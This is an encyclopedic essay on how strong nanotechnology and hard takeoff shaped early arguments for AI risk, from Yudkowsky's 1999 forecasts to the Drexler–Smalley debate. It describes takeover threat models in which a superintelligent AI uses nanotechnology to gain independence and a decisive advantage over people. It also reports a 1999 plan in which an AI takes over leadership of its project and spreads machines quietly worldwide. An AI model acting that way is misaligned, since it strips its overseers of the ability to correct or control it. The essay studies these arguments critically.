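# Strong nanotechnology and hard takeoff in early arguments for AI risk

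## The argument and where it came from

Strong nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which programmable machines would build almost anything, including more of their own machinery, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. From the late 1990s to the early 2010s, it featured prominently in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Several authors assumed that a sufficiently capable AI could develop strong nanotechnology very fast. They argued that such an AI would gain overwhelming power over the physical world within days or weeks, and that humanity would have to get the first one's goals right because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

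### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and alignment

The AI in these arguments is a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The usual account of how one would arise goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements that had previously been beyond them, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an *intelligence explosion*.

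How fast an AI could improve itself depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more effort. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the balance between these effects the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is roughly how much extra intelligence an AI gains for the intelligence it uses to improve itself. If the return stays high, AI might go from roughly human-level to overwhelmingly superior in only hours to weeks. This is called a *hard takeoff*, or "FOOM" in Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate on the subject in late 2008.

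Others used the word *Singularity* for the creation of intelligence greater than ours. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected it within thirty years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. So the people who began to write about AI and nanotechnology together in the late 1990s expected to live through the events they described.

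*Alignment* is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The early texts use the term "Friendly AI" instead, and Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the aim as benevolent motivations that stay stable while the AI improves itself. The worry is that an AI with quite different goals could endanger people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the energy and raw materials they need to stay alive.

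Much of the early writing on this problem came from a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, which started work in July 2000 and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up the plan for it and became its best-known author. Nanotechnology was a major reason he wanted such an institute. At first he thought people would use it against each other, not that an AI would use it against people.

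### Nanotechnology as the rival danger

On 5 January 1999 a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, invited guesses about the next major inventions. In his reply, *Major Technologies* (1999), Yudkowsky expected the first applications of nanotechnology to be "entirely destructive". He thought researchers would naively publish what they knew, and somebody would use it to turn the Earth into *grey goo*, a mass of self-copying machines that has consumed everything else as raw material. Even if that didn't happen, the threat of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war. He thought humanity's best hope was a *seed AI*, a program that starts below human level and keeps redesigning itself until it is far above that level.

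He also listed precautions for the laboratories. Researchers should work in groups of three, because pairs would not be enough, and take the best available truth tests. Ideally, the equipment would be on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he granted this was unlikely. He expected the matter to be over, one way or the other, by about 2025, or 2005 at the earliest and 2040 at the latest.

Yudkowsky gave more exact figures in March, in a message that den Otter (1999), another member of the list, quoted in order to dispute it in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, but his most realistic date for "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology, was some time before 2015. His most optimistic date for Elisson, the AI he planned to build, was 2006,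 and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of these dates. On the middle estimates, the war would come at least five years before the AI that was supposed to prevent it. Humanity would survive mainly if the AI came early or the war came late, and he thought he could work only on the first. The 30% is his figure for humanity surviving at all. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology in that passage, but the two messages together leave little doubt that he considered it the main threat. He rejected the alternative of enhancing human beings until one became the first superintelligence, because that would take nanotechnology far more advanced than one person would need to destroy the world, and the less advanced kind would arrive first. His realistic date for such enhancement was 2040, and his earliest was 2025.

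Yudkowsky still did not think AI was safe. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as calling our treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip". But he thought a good outcome from superintelligence, even allowing for everything that had to go right first, was about ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined. Brown disagreed with the starting premise, because he thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without an early seed AI.

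Den Otter made the opposite objection. He thought Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology, which he described as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underrated superintelligence. He argued that a mind beyond human understanding would have everyone at its mercy, so a rational person should do almost anything to delay the Singularity, and perhaps move to Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied the same day in a message with the same title, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He wrote that a world with neither danger was not possible and that a self-sustaining Mars colony was impractical. Between "ravenous goo" and a superintelligence, he would gamble on the superintelligence, because it had a significant chance of being benevolent, while the goo was certain to eat you. He concluded that the best policy was to build an AI as fast as possible.

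This reasoning holds up fairly well if its premises are right. If one danger is nearly certain to kill everybody and the other has an even chance of doing so, it is better to risk the second. But the premises are poorly supported. In October another list member, Xiaoguang Li, summarised the grounds for thinking the first danger nearly certain, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in *Re: >H: The next 100 months* (1999). Li's summary was that nanowar is "virtually certain" because destruction is easier than construction and humanity has a poor record with earlier technologies. Both observations are reasonable, but they don't establish when nanowar would happen or that it is close to certain.

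Yudkowsky turned the forecast into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), the document that proposed the Institute. It names nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the best candidate for bringing about the Singularity. People therefore had to create an AI to reach the Singularity, and had to do so before nanotechnology arrived to avoid extinction. He set 2010 as the target date, preferably 2005, and stressed that these were deadlines, not predictions. In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed designing survival stations in space in advance, so that some people would outlive a nanotechnological war. He also proposed a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would write ahead of time and start as soon as nanotechnology produced computers fast enough to run it. He thought this the most effective preparation, because it would shorten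 the dangerous interval between the first nanotechnology and the first superintelligence to little more than the time needed to build the computers.

There was no nanotechnological war by 2015, and no seed AI made itself superintelligent by 2020. Of the limits Yudkowsky gave in 1999, only the latest, 2040 in his January message, has not passed. The missed dates count heavily against the case for haste, which depended on them, but they don't show whether strong nanotechnology is possible or how dangerous it would be.

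Bostrom gave a version of the case for haste that does not depend on predicted dates. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might end, he argued that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. Humanity would have to face the risks of superintelligence sooner or later. If superintelligence came first, it could advise on policy and would speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the period in which dangerous self-copying machines exist without adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

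The argument is easier to inspect in symbols, which Bostrom did not use. Let *s* be the chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, *n* the chance of surviving nanotechnology without a superintelligence to help, and *n\** the chance of surviving it with that help. Then the chance of surviving both is

- *s* × *n\** if superintelligence comes first,
- *n* × *s* if nanotechnology comes first.

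As long as *n\** is larger than *n*, superintelligence first is the better order, whatever the value of *s*. The argument is strong because it works for pessimists about AI as well as optimists. But it assumes that *s* is the same for both orders, and a rush to build superintelligence early could easily lower it. For example, if we invent the values *s* = 0.5, *n* = 0.6 and *n\** = 0.9, superintelligence first gives 0.45 and the other order gives 0.30. If haste lowers *s* to 0.3 for superintelligence first, its result falls to 0.27 and the other order becomes better. Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Institute later raised a very similar worry, warning in 2010 of an AI "arms race" that might go to whichever competitor was most willing to give up safety for speed.

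### How the rival became the AI's tool

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would make nanotechnology arrive sooner. He counted this as a benefit, since the defences would arrive sooner too. But if an AI can speed up the technology for humanity's sake, it can presumably also do so for its own purposes.

Yudkowsky had been thinking along these lines since 1999, when he saw the prospect as good news. Someone on the Extropians list had described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that people might not survive, and he disagreed in *Re: Singularity?* (30 August 1999). He wrote that it would take one worldwide computer network, some freely available seed AI code and a laboratory that somebody had left connected to the Internet at Zyvex, a company working on molecular manufacturing, and that everything would then be over "before anyone has time to panic".

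In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two levels of intelligence. At one, the AI could take over leadership of the project from its human makers, and at the other it could create "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology. He thought an AI would very probably reach both at almost the same time. So that a newly superhuman AI would not have to rent a laboratory without attracting notice, he suggested that the Institute keep one in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope (which can image and move single atoms), a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected the AI to get from there to full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, and put the range at a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong. In his plan, the finished machines would then spread quietly over the world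 until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

So in the same document, Yudkowsky argues both that AI must be built before nanotechnology and that the AI will use nanotechnology to save everybody. These claims are consistent because the danger depends on who gets nanotechnology first. But the whole outcome then depends on the AI's goals, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had little to say about them beyond the coin toss.

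Yudkowsky took up the question in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length text that the Institute published in June 2001 and for which Drexler wrote a commendation. It treats the AI's attitude to people as a matter of design, which the designers can get wrong. (In a 2004 message, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky called his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.) Once an AI's attitude to people was in doubt, the prospect of it using nanotechnology became a reason for alarm.

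Yudkowsky introduces the argument by asking what makes an assumption conservative, and says that it depends on the job. Someone estimating a toll bridge's income is conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer who has to keep the bridge standing is conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He then lists assumptions that a cautious forecaster would make about AI and pairs them with those that a cautious designer of Friendly AI should make. Three of the pairs concern the subject of this report.

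| Matter | Cautious assumption for a forecaster | Cautious assumption for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rise beyond human level | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| The AI's dependence on people | It works inside the human economy and must cooperate to survive | It has strong nanotechnology of its own, and with it a drastic advantage in power |
| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version to go beyond human level must contain no error that people cannot recover from |

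The right-hand column contains most of the argument that later writers took over: a hard takeoff, an AI that does not depend on anyone, and a single attempt. In this passage, though, Yudkowsky treats them as conditions that a design should be able to withstand. He reasons that an AI that stays friendly when it has strong nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it controls city traffic, but that the reverse may not hold. By strict arithmetic, he adds, a 0.1% chance that an AI will decide the fate of billions deserves as much preparation as the certainty that an AI will control the traffic of a few million people. He does not accept the arithmetic as it stands, but he thinks it shows that the choice of scenario should take account of stakes as well as probabilities.

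A few pages later, Yudkowsky writes that he pictures an extremely powerful AI after an ultrarapid takeoff both because it is the conservative assumption and because he thinks it "actually the most likely scenario". In his default case, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then reaches nanotechnology by the quickest route that physical processes allow. This gives it, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. Readers who later took the argument as a forecast were therefore not misreading him.

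*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) also describes a specific route to nanotechnology. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence of the chain was then a famous unsolved problem. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI able to solve it would have nanotechnology in the time commercial laboratories take to make DNA to order and turn it into proteins. He immediately added that such material abilities were "probably not truly necessary", because an intelligence beyond the human level would be enormously powerful with or without them. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which the Institute recommended as the general overview of the subject, uses the protein route again.

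Writers outside the Institute also linked the two technologies, sometimes on a longer timescale. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* appeared on his website in November 2007, gave a talk that month at a meeting on the future of nanotechnology. He said that whichever technology came first would probably lead to the other within a few years, compared with the hours or weeks in *The Plan to Singularity*. Nanotechnology would yield computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain directly, even if people understood little about how it works. AI could remove the last obstacles to nanotechnology. He too concluded that people had to think about the two together, and he spent the rest of the session asking his audience what rules a society with both should have.

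### The argument in numbered form

None of these texts sets out the argument as a list of steps. Assembled from them, it runs as follows.

1. Strong nanotechnology is physically possible. This is the *possibility premise*.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could develop strong nanotechnology in days to months. This is the *speed premise*.
3. An AI with strong nanotechnology would no longer need human labour, industry or trade. This is the *independence premise*.
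4. Therefore the rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelmingly superior AI would take hours to weeks, and would usually happen within one project. This is the *hard takeoff*.
5. Therefore alignment must work on the first AI able to take over, because nobody could correct a failure. This is the *first-try claim*.

The list relies on two assumptions from the wider case for AI risk. The first is that some AI will become capable enough for step 2 to apply to it, which the argument for an intelligence explosion is meant to support. The second is that an AI with the wrong goals would use its power in ways that harm people.

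The hard takeoff needs steps 1 and 2, at least if "overwhelmingly superior" includes power over the physical world as well as better thinking. An AI might improve its own software within hours on the computers it already has. To use that gain to build new machines at a similar pace, it would need a very fast way of making things, and these authors had strong nanotechnology in mind. The development time would also have to be at the fast end of the range in step 2, since several months would be too long for a takeoff of hours to weeks. The hard takeoff doesn't need step 3, because an AI that still bought its supplies from people could in principle rise just as fast, provided they delivered them.

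Step 3 is the essential one for the first-try claim, and it requires steps 1 and 2, because the AI must be able to get the technology before it can support itself with it. As long as an AI depends on power stations, chip factories and people to run them, those people have some control over it and some chance to undo a mistake. Once it can provide all of this for itself, they lose that control, and the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Step 4 also supports the claim, because a rise that takes only days leaves people no time to notice that something has gone wrong and no long series of slightly weaker AIs to practise on.

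## What strong nanotechnology means

Most of what these writers assumed about nanotechnology comes from two books by Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which he wrote for general readers, he complains that we still handle atoms "in unruly herds". A chemist mixes trillions of molecules in a flask and lets them collide, and a machinist cuts metal without controlling where any single atom ends up. Drexler wanted machines that could do *mechanosynthesis*, which means holding a reactive molecule and pressing it against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that a bond forms only there. His earlier paper *Molecular engineering* (1981) argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build such machines.

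The second book, *Nanosystems* (1992), is the technical one. It grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. The book covers topics from the physics of vibrating molecules to the layout of a complete factory.

Strong nanotechnology, as both books describe it, is precise, programmable, self-replicating and general, meaning that it could make a very wide range of products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two nanotechnology researchers, points out that even *Engines of Creation* says its machines could not build everything that could exist. Drexler usually claims that they could make whatever modern industry makes, and more.

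### One manufacturing cycle

The basic device in *Nanosystems* is a tiny robot arm of about four million atoms. Drexler described how such an arm works in a popular account of 1991, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. With the feedstock system from *Nanosystems* added at the start, one cycle goes like this:

1. Small organic molecules enter from a solution. A sorting mechanism picks out the right kind and turns each one the right way round.
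2. A molecule, or a few atoms from it, goes onto a disposable tool, rather like a staple into a single-shot stapler.
3. The loaded tool travels up a tube inside the arm, and clamps lock it in place at the tip.
4. The arm leans over and presses the tool against the workpiece. The atoms react with the surface and stay there when the arm pulls back.
5. The empty tool goes back down the tube, a fresh one comes up, and the arm moves a few atom-widths to the next site.

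All of this takes about a millionth of a second. The main difficulty is that everything vibrates at room temperature, so the tip of the arm wanders. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the typical size of the wandering is

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. Now suppose, as a simplification, that a bond forms in the wrong place whenever the tip strays by more than 0.1 nanometres. An error rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup> then takes a stiffness of about 14 newtons per metre, and one in 10<sup>15</sup> takes about 27. Doubling the stiffness makes errors ten million times rarer, because large excursions are so improbable. This is why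 Drexler wanted thick, stubby arms, and why he designed most parts in *diamondoid*, meaning stiff solids with dense networks of strong bonds, like diamond.

An arm that adds a few atoms at a time cannot make anything large by itself. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* estimates that it would take more than a billion years to make one gram, even at a million atoms per second. Drexler proposed using enormous numbers of devices and joining their output in stages. The smallest machines make blocks, larger machines join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to the finished product. If each stage joins a thousand pieces, about ten stages would get from molecules to a car. A *nanofactory* is a box that contains all of these stages. According to *Nanofactory*, a page on Freitas and Merkle's website, it would need to be supplied with simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or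 acetylene, traces of a few other elements, electrical power and cooling.

### The figures in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible and practically realizable. The charity evaluator GiveWell reproduces the list in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), as does Jacob Rintamaki in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). The error rates below come from later chapters of *Nanosystems*.

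| Quantity | Claim |
|---|---|
| Precision of placement | About 0.1 nanometres |
| Rate of placement | More than a million operations per second for each device |
| Error rate | As poor as one in 10<sup>8</sup> for a first, minimal device; one in 10<sup>15</sup> for mature systems |
| Output | A 1 kg object in less than 10,000 seconds (2 hours 47 minutes) |
| Growth | Production equipment doubles in less than 10,000 seconds |
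| Computing | 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt; compact machines that run 10<sup>21</sup> instructions per second |

These results come from design calculations, and nobody has built the machines. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic, thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds the book gives. He counts only a handful of relevant experiments.

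The figures are at least consistent with each other. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. Placing them in 10,000 seconds, at a million per second per arm, would take about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> arms. At four million atoms each, the arms would weigh less than half a gram in total, without their supports and power supply. They would easily fit in the desktop factory that Drexler describes in a later chapter, which weighs about 1 kg and makes about 1 kg of product an hour. The computing figures agree too. At 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt, a machine that runs 10<sup>21</sup> instructions per second draws 100 kilowatts, which is exactly as much heat as a cooling system on Drexler's list can remove from one cubic centimetre.

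Drexler is less careful about errors in his popular account, where he gives an error rate of one in a trillion and says that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a kilogram of diamond would have some fifty trillion faults, or about one in every cube two thousandths of a millimetre across. A table could easily tolerate this, but a computer would have to be designed to allow for faulty parts, and *Nanosystems* includes a section on redundancy.

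### What does not count

The word "nanotechnology" now covers much that has little to do with Drexler. The US government's research programme applies it to any work that uses unusual effects at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres. That includes carbon nanotubes and other *nanomaterials*, which are made by fairly conventional processes and cannot manufacture anything. Ordinary chemistry can make molecules with every atom in the right place, but the molecules meet by drifting in solution, and a chemist has to work out a new procedure for each product.

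A scanning probe microscope comes closer to strong nanotechnology. In 1990, researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms on a very cold nickel surface. The researchers controlled precisely where each atom went, but the microscope moved atoms one by one across a flat surface and could not make another microscope.

Living cells are the hardest case, because they contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome reads a genetic message and joins small molecules into a protein in the order the message specifies. The result is precise, and a biologist can change it by changing the message. But a ribosome makes only one kind of bond, and the protein then folds itself into shape. According to the US National Academies, a bacterial ribosome will also assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA. Drexler's machines would instead make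 many kinds of bonds and hold the parts in position while doing so.

A bacterium with engineered genes is programmable and precise, and it copies itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes per generation, almost exactly what Drexler assumed for his first replicator. But bacteria lack generality. An engineered bacterium can make a drug, and it might make a terrible weapon, but it cannot make a computer chip or a power station. It also depends on other organisms for its food. The computer scientist Nick Szabo makes this point in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* and suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He suspects that replicators have to trade generality against speed. So an engineered bacterium isn't strong nanotechnology, though it might be a step towards it. If its proteins worked as machine parts, they could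 help to build stiffer machinery, roughly the route that Drexler proposed in 1981 and that Yudkowsky gave his AI in *Creating Friendly AI*.

A factory might make 99% of its own parts by weight but have to buy the remaining 1%, perhaps its control chips. If the supplier delivers 1 kg of chips a day, the factory can add at most 100 kg of machinery a day, however large it has already become. Its growth is then steady rather than exponential, and the supplier can stop it by withholding the chips. Such a factory would still be an extraordinary manufacturing technology, and for most purposes it would be fair to call it self-replicating, but the independence premise requires it to make the last 1% as well.

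### Replication and its limits

Complete self-replication would be valuable because it could make complex machinery cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* observes that potatoes contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound, because a potato can make more potatoes. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagines a self-replicating machine of about a billion atoms, with several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

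Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for one machine to make 36 copies. Because each copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion machines.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kg, so all 69 billion machines together would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. But the population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day", and after a little over 29 hours it would contain as much carbon as all life on Earth.

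In the bottle, this ends when the chemicals run out. *Engines of Creation* also considers a tougher replicator that could survive on materials outside the bottle. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This is the *grey goo* that worried Yudkowsky in 1999. The machines need not be grey or gooey, as the name was meant to suggest that something able to wipe out all life might still be less interesting than crabgrass.

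Robert Freitas examined the idea in detail in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem. Freitas worked at Zyvex, the company whose laboratory Yudkowsky had imagined an AI taking over. He first considered a smaller replicator that needs only 100 seconds per generation, and assumed that nothing would slow it down. It would convert the biosphere in about two hours. He then looked for factors that would slow it down.

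Distance does little to limit how fast the machines can spread. Machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres per second need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes if somebody releases them at a million evenly spaced sites.

The machines could not simply consume the planet, because rock contains far too little energy. Living things contain carbon and about ten times as much energy per square metre of land as a cloudless day's sunshine delivers. But their elements are in the wrong proportions for Drexler's designs, which contain between 4% and 8% sulfur, compared with about 0.2% in living things. Freitas estimated that gathering enough sulfur might make replicators built to those designs take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. A better design might need less of the scarce elements, and Freitas considered one made almost entirely of carbon,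 hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which would need only air and sunlight. Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, doubted that anybody could build it, since most designs of any size use some heavier atoms.

The strictest limit is heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of such machinery releases about 100 million joules. For a biosphere of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg, this comes to roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, as much as the Earth receives from the sun in about a month. If the replicators took 20 months to convert the biosphere, they would add between 5% and 6% to the heat from sunlight. The heat that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature would rise by about a quarter of that percentage, or some 4 °C. Freitas chose 4 °C as the smallest warming that climatologists would quickly notice. If the last doubling took about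 two weeks, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water.

So the machines gain almost all their weight after their growth has stopped being exponential. In one of Freitas's examples, the heat limit takes effect when the machines weigh 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of the biosphere. About 17 doublings remain. At 100 seconds each, these would take less than half an hour, but the heat limit stretches them to seven months, because each doubling requires building twice as much as the one before and the machines can't release heat any faster.

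This makes grey goo within days look very unlikely, but doesn't prove it impossible. If the machines could give off a thousand times less heat, the last doubling might take about 1,000 seconds, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. He also assumed that the heat would stay near the surface because the replicators would have no good way to spread it through the oceans and land. If it did spread evenly through them, he estimated, all the energy in the biosphere would warm them by about 0.01 °C. Peter McCluskey, writing on another mailing list, thought he saw three ways around the heat limit.

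Freitas concluded that people would notice grey goo in time to deploy defences. Finney objected that the defences Freitas had in mind, which would have to check every cell on the planet, were far more advanced than the goo and would come much too late. Yudkowsky agreed with Finney, and they were right that a warning is of little use to people who have no way to respond. Still, the heat limit weakens the 1999 case for haste, which depended on grey goo being both quick and unstoppable.

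### From free replicators to fixed factories

Drexler had begun to move away from free-floating replicators before Freitas wrote. In the factory that *Nanosystems* describes, no single device can copy itself. Each arm or conveyor does one job, and only the factory as a whole can make every part it contains. Such a device does not need its own computer or any means of gathering fuel or raw materials, and it would do nothing outside the factory. In his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler left the word "nanotechnology" to the materials scientists and wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing". He told GiveWell that grey goo could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design it. He also suggested that manufacturers could build nanofactories that make only a limited list of products, excluding weapons.

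The fixed factory addresses the fear of an accident, but it protects much less against deliberate misuse, because the factories can still multiply exponentially. A 1 kg factory that makes its own weight every hour could become 1,000 tonnes of factories in 20 hours. At 100 million joules per kilogram built, those factories would use about 29 gigawatts, the output of some thirty large power stations, and would have to get it from the grid or from their feedstock. From then on, they could grow only as fast as they or somebody else built power supplies for them.

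An AI that wanted power over the physical world would lose little if grey goo were impossible, because a factory that makes a very wide range of products could supply it with chips and generators as well as weapons. The independence premise relies on this generality. The short doubling time matters for the hard takeoff. Through self-replication, a first device too small to see could grow into an industry without anyone else's machinery. Limiting the factory to a list of permitted products would not help much if the AI had designed the factory itself.

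Denser computing hardware could also make the AI itself more capable. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, gives a laptop with a billion processors as an example of what a desktop nanofactory might make. An AI that could make such computers could run on them faster or in more copies, and so do more work on the next design.

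## Whether strong nanotechnology is physically possible

Drexler's figures may be consistent, but his machines could still fail for a reason he never considered. The possibility premise requires only that some design would work, regardless of who builds it or when, so it could be true even if people needed a thousand years to build one.

### Physical law and living cells

The simplest argument for the premise is that no known law of physics rules such machines out. The products are stable arrangements of atoms, many of the reactions that would build them release energy, and a stiff enough arm can hold a molecule in place despite thermal vibration.

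Even if a structure would be stable once finished, there may be no workable way to build it. A stone arch, for example, will fall if left unsupported before the keystone is in place. A half-finished molecular part likewise has to keep its shape until the next atoms arrive, and the tool that places them has to release them. The machine must also be able to make every part of itself by such steps. Physical law doesn't guarantee that any sequence of steps meets all these requirements.

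Living cells are an existence proof of molecular machinery. Their ribosomes follow a programme, form bonds reliably despite violent thermal motion, and help to make more ribosomes. Any objection that would rule out all molecular machinery, such as the claim that heat or quantum uncertainty must wreck it, has to be wrong, because it would rule out bacteria too.

But cells show only that machinery like their own is possible, which gives little support to the generality and speed that strong nanotechnology requires. A cell makes its proteins from about twenty kinds of amino acid, and it does so in water, which the chains need to fold. No cell builds a block of diamond or a copper wire. Ribosomes are also slow: a bacterial one adds about twenty amino acids a second, while Drexler's arm would perform a million operations in that time.

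### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, made the best-known attack on the premise. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and that December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three more letters. The dispute was about *assemblers*, Drexler's early name for devices that do mechanosynthesis. Baum (2003) explains in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Smalley also feared that talk of dangerous replicators would erode public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought it more dangerous to reassure the public with false claims of impossibility.

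In his original objections, Smalley assumed that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom around the reaction site. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they too would be made of atoms, and too sticky to release an atom once it had bonded to them. The Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

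Drexler replied that no design of his had such fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, and the bonds between its atoms would hold them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, so fingers can't be necessary. Smalley answered that controlling the several atoms in a molecule would take even more fingers than controlling a single atom. That doesn't answer Drexler's point about the bonds, and the fat-fingers objection fails.

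Stickiness is a more serious problem, whatever the shape of the tool. The tool holds its cargo by a chemical bond, and when it pulls back, it may break the cargo's new bond to the workpiece. Drexler's solution was to choose the bonds and movements so that the tool's bond to the cargo would break instead. A diagram with the letters shows a tool that attaches carbon to a workpiece, twists through 90 degrees to break one half of a double bond, and then pulls to break the other half.

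Smalley then argued that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and so can't make silicon, steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or anything that is unstable in water. If they work without water, he said, they depend on a chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his nanofactories contain no enzymes, and that skilled chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes. He said conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in place of the liquid, and neighbouring groups of atoms could imitate a solvent's other effects. This is a fair answer to the claim that precise chemistry needs water, but it weakens Drexler's existence proof, because the enzymes and ribosomes he had cited work in water.

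Smalley also asked how the machine would find the right tool, notice damage and correct errors. Drexler said these were systems engineering problems, which designers solve with computers, conveyors and enough spare parts to tolerate failures. But spare parts help only if failures are fairly rare, and the failure rate depends on the chemistry.

The best objection comes in Smalley's last letter. Two molecules will react if an arm pushes them together, he wrote, but usually not in the way you want. The arm controls their motion in only a few directions, while the course of a reaction depends on how all the atoms move. Twenty atoms, for example, have sixty coordinates, and an arm can set at most six, three for position and three for orientation. Drexler had written that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the engineer must choose other conditions or another product. Smalley had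 never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably would form anything but "a very, very short list".

The sixty coordinates don't make the chemistry impossible. A chemist using a flask controls none of them directly, yet the atoms repeatedly form the same product if it is the easiest one to reach. An arm adds control over where the molecules meet. But the easiest product may not be the one the engineer wants, and chemists have to test each reaction to find out. Smalley gave a good reason for doubt, which Drexler's calculations could not remove, but he did not prove that the chemistry was impossible.

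Drexler ended his open letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. In the same remark, Smalley said that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, as Drexler seems to have done.

### Surfaces, heat and water

Other physicists have been more concerned with the materials than with single reactions. In a very small part, a large share of the atoms are on the surface. In a cube of diamond three nanometres wide, the share is about one in six. Surface atoms lack neighbours on one side, so they readily bond with each other or with anything else that comes near, and this may change the part's shape. Capping the surface with hydrogen usually prevents this, but an arm can build only where the hydrogen has been removed.

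Early simulations by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues show how awkward this is. They modelled a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms on a small cage of carbon and germanium. If two of these tools touched, they could fuse, or one could pull hydrogen off the other and become useless. The tool also left the carbon pair on a diamond surface in only one of five simulated attempts, though it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation.

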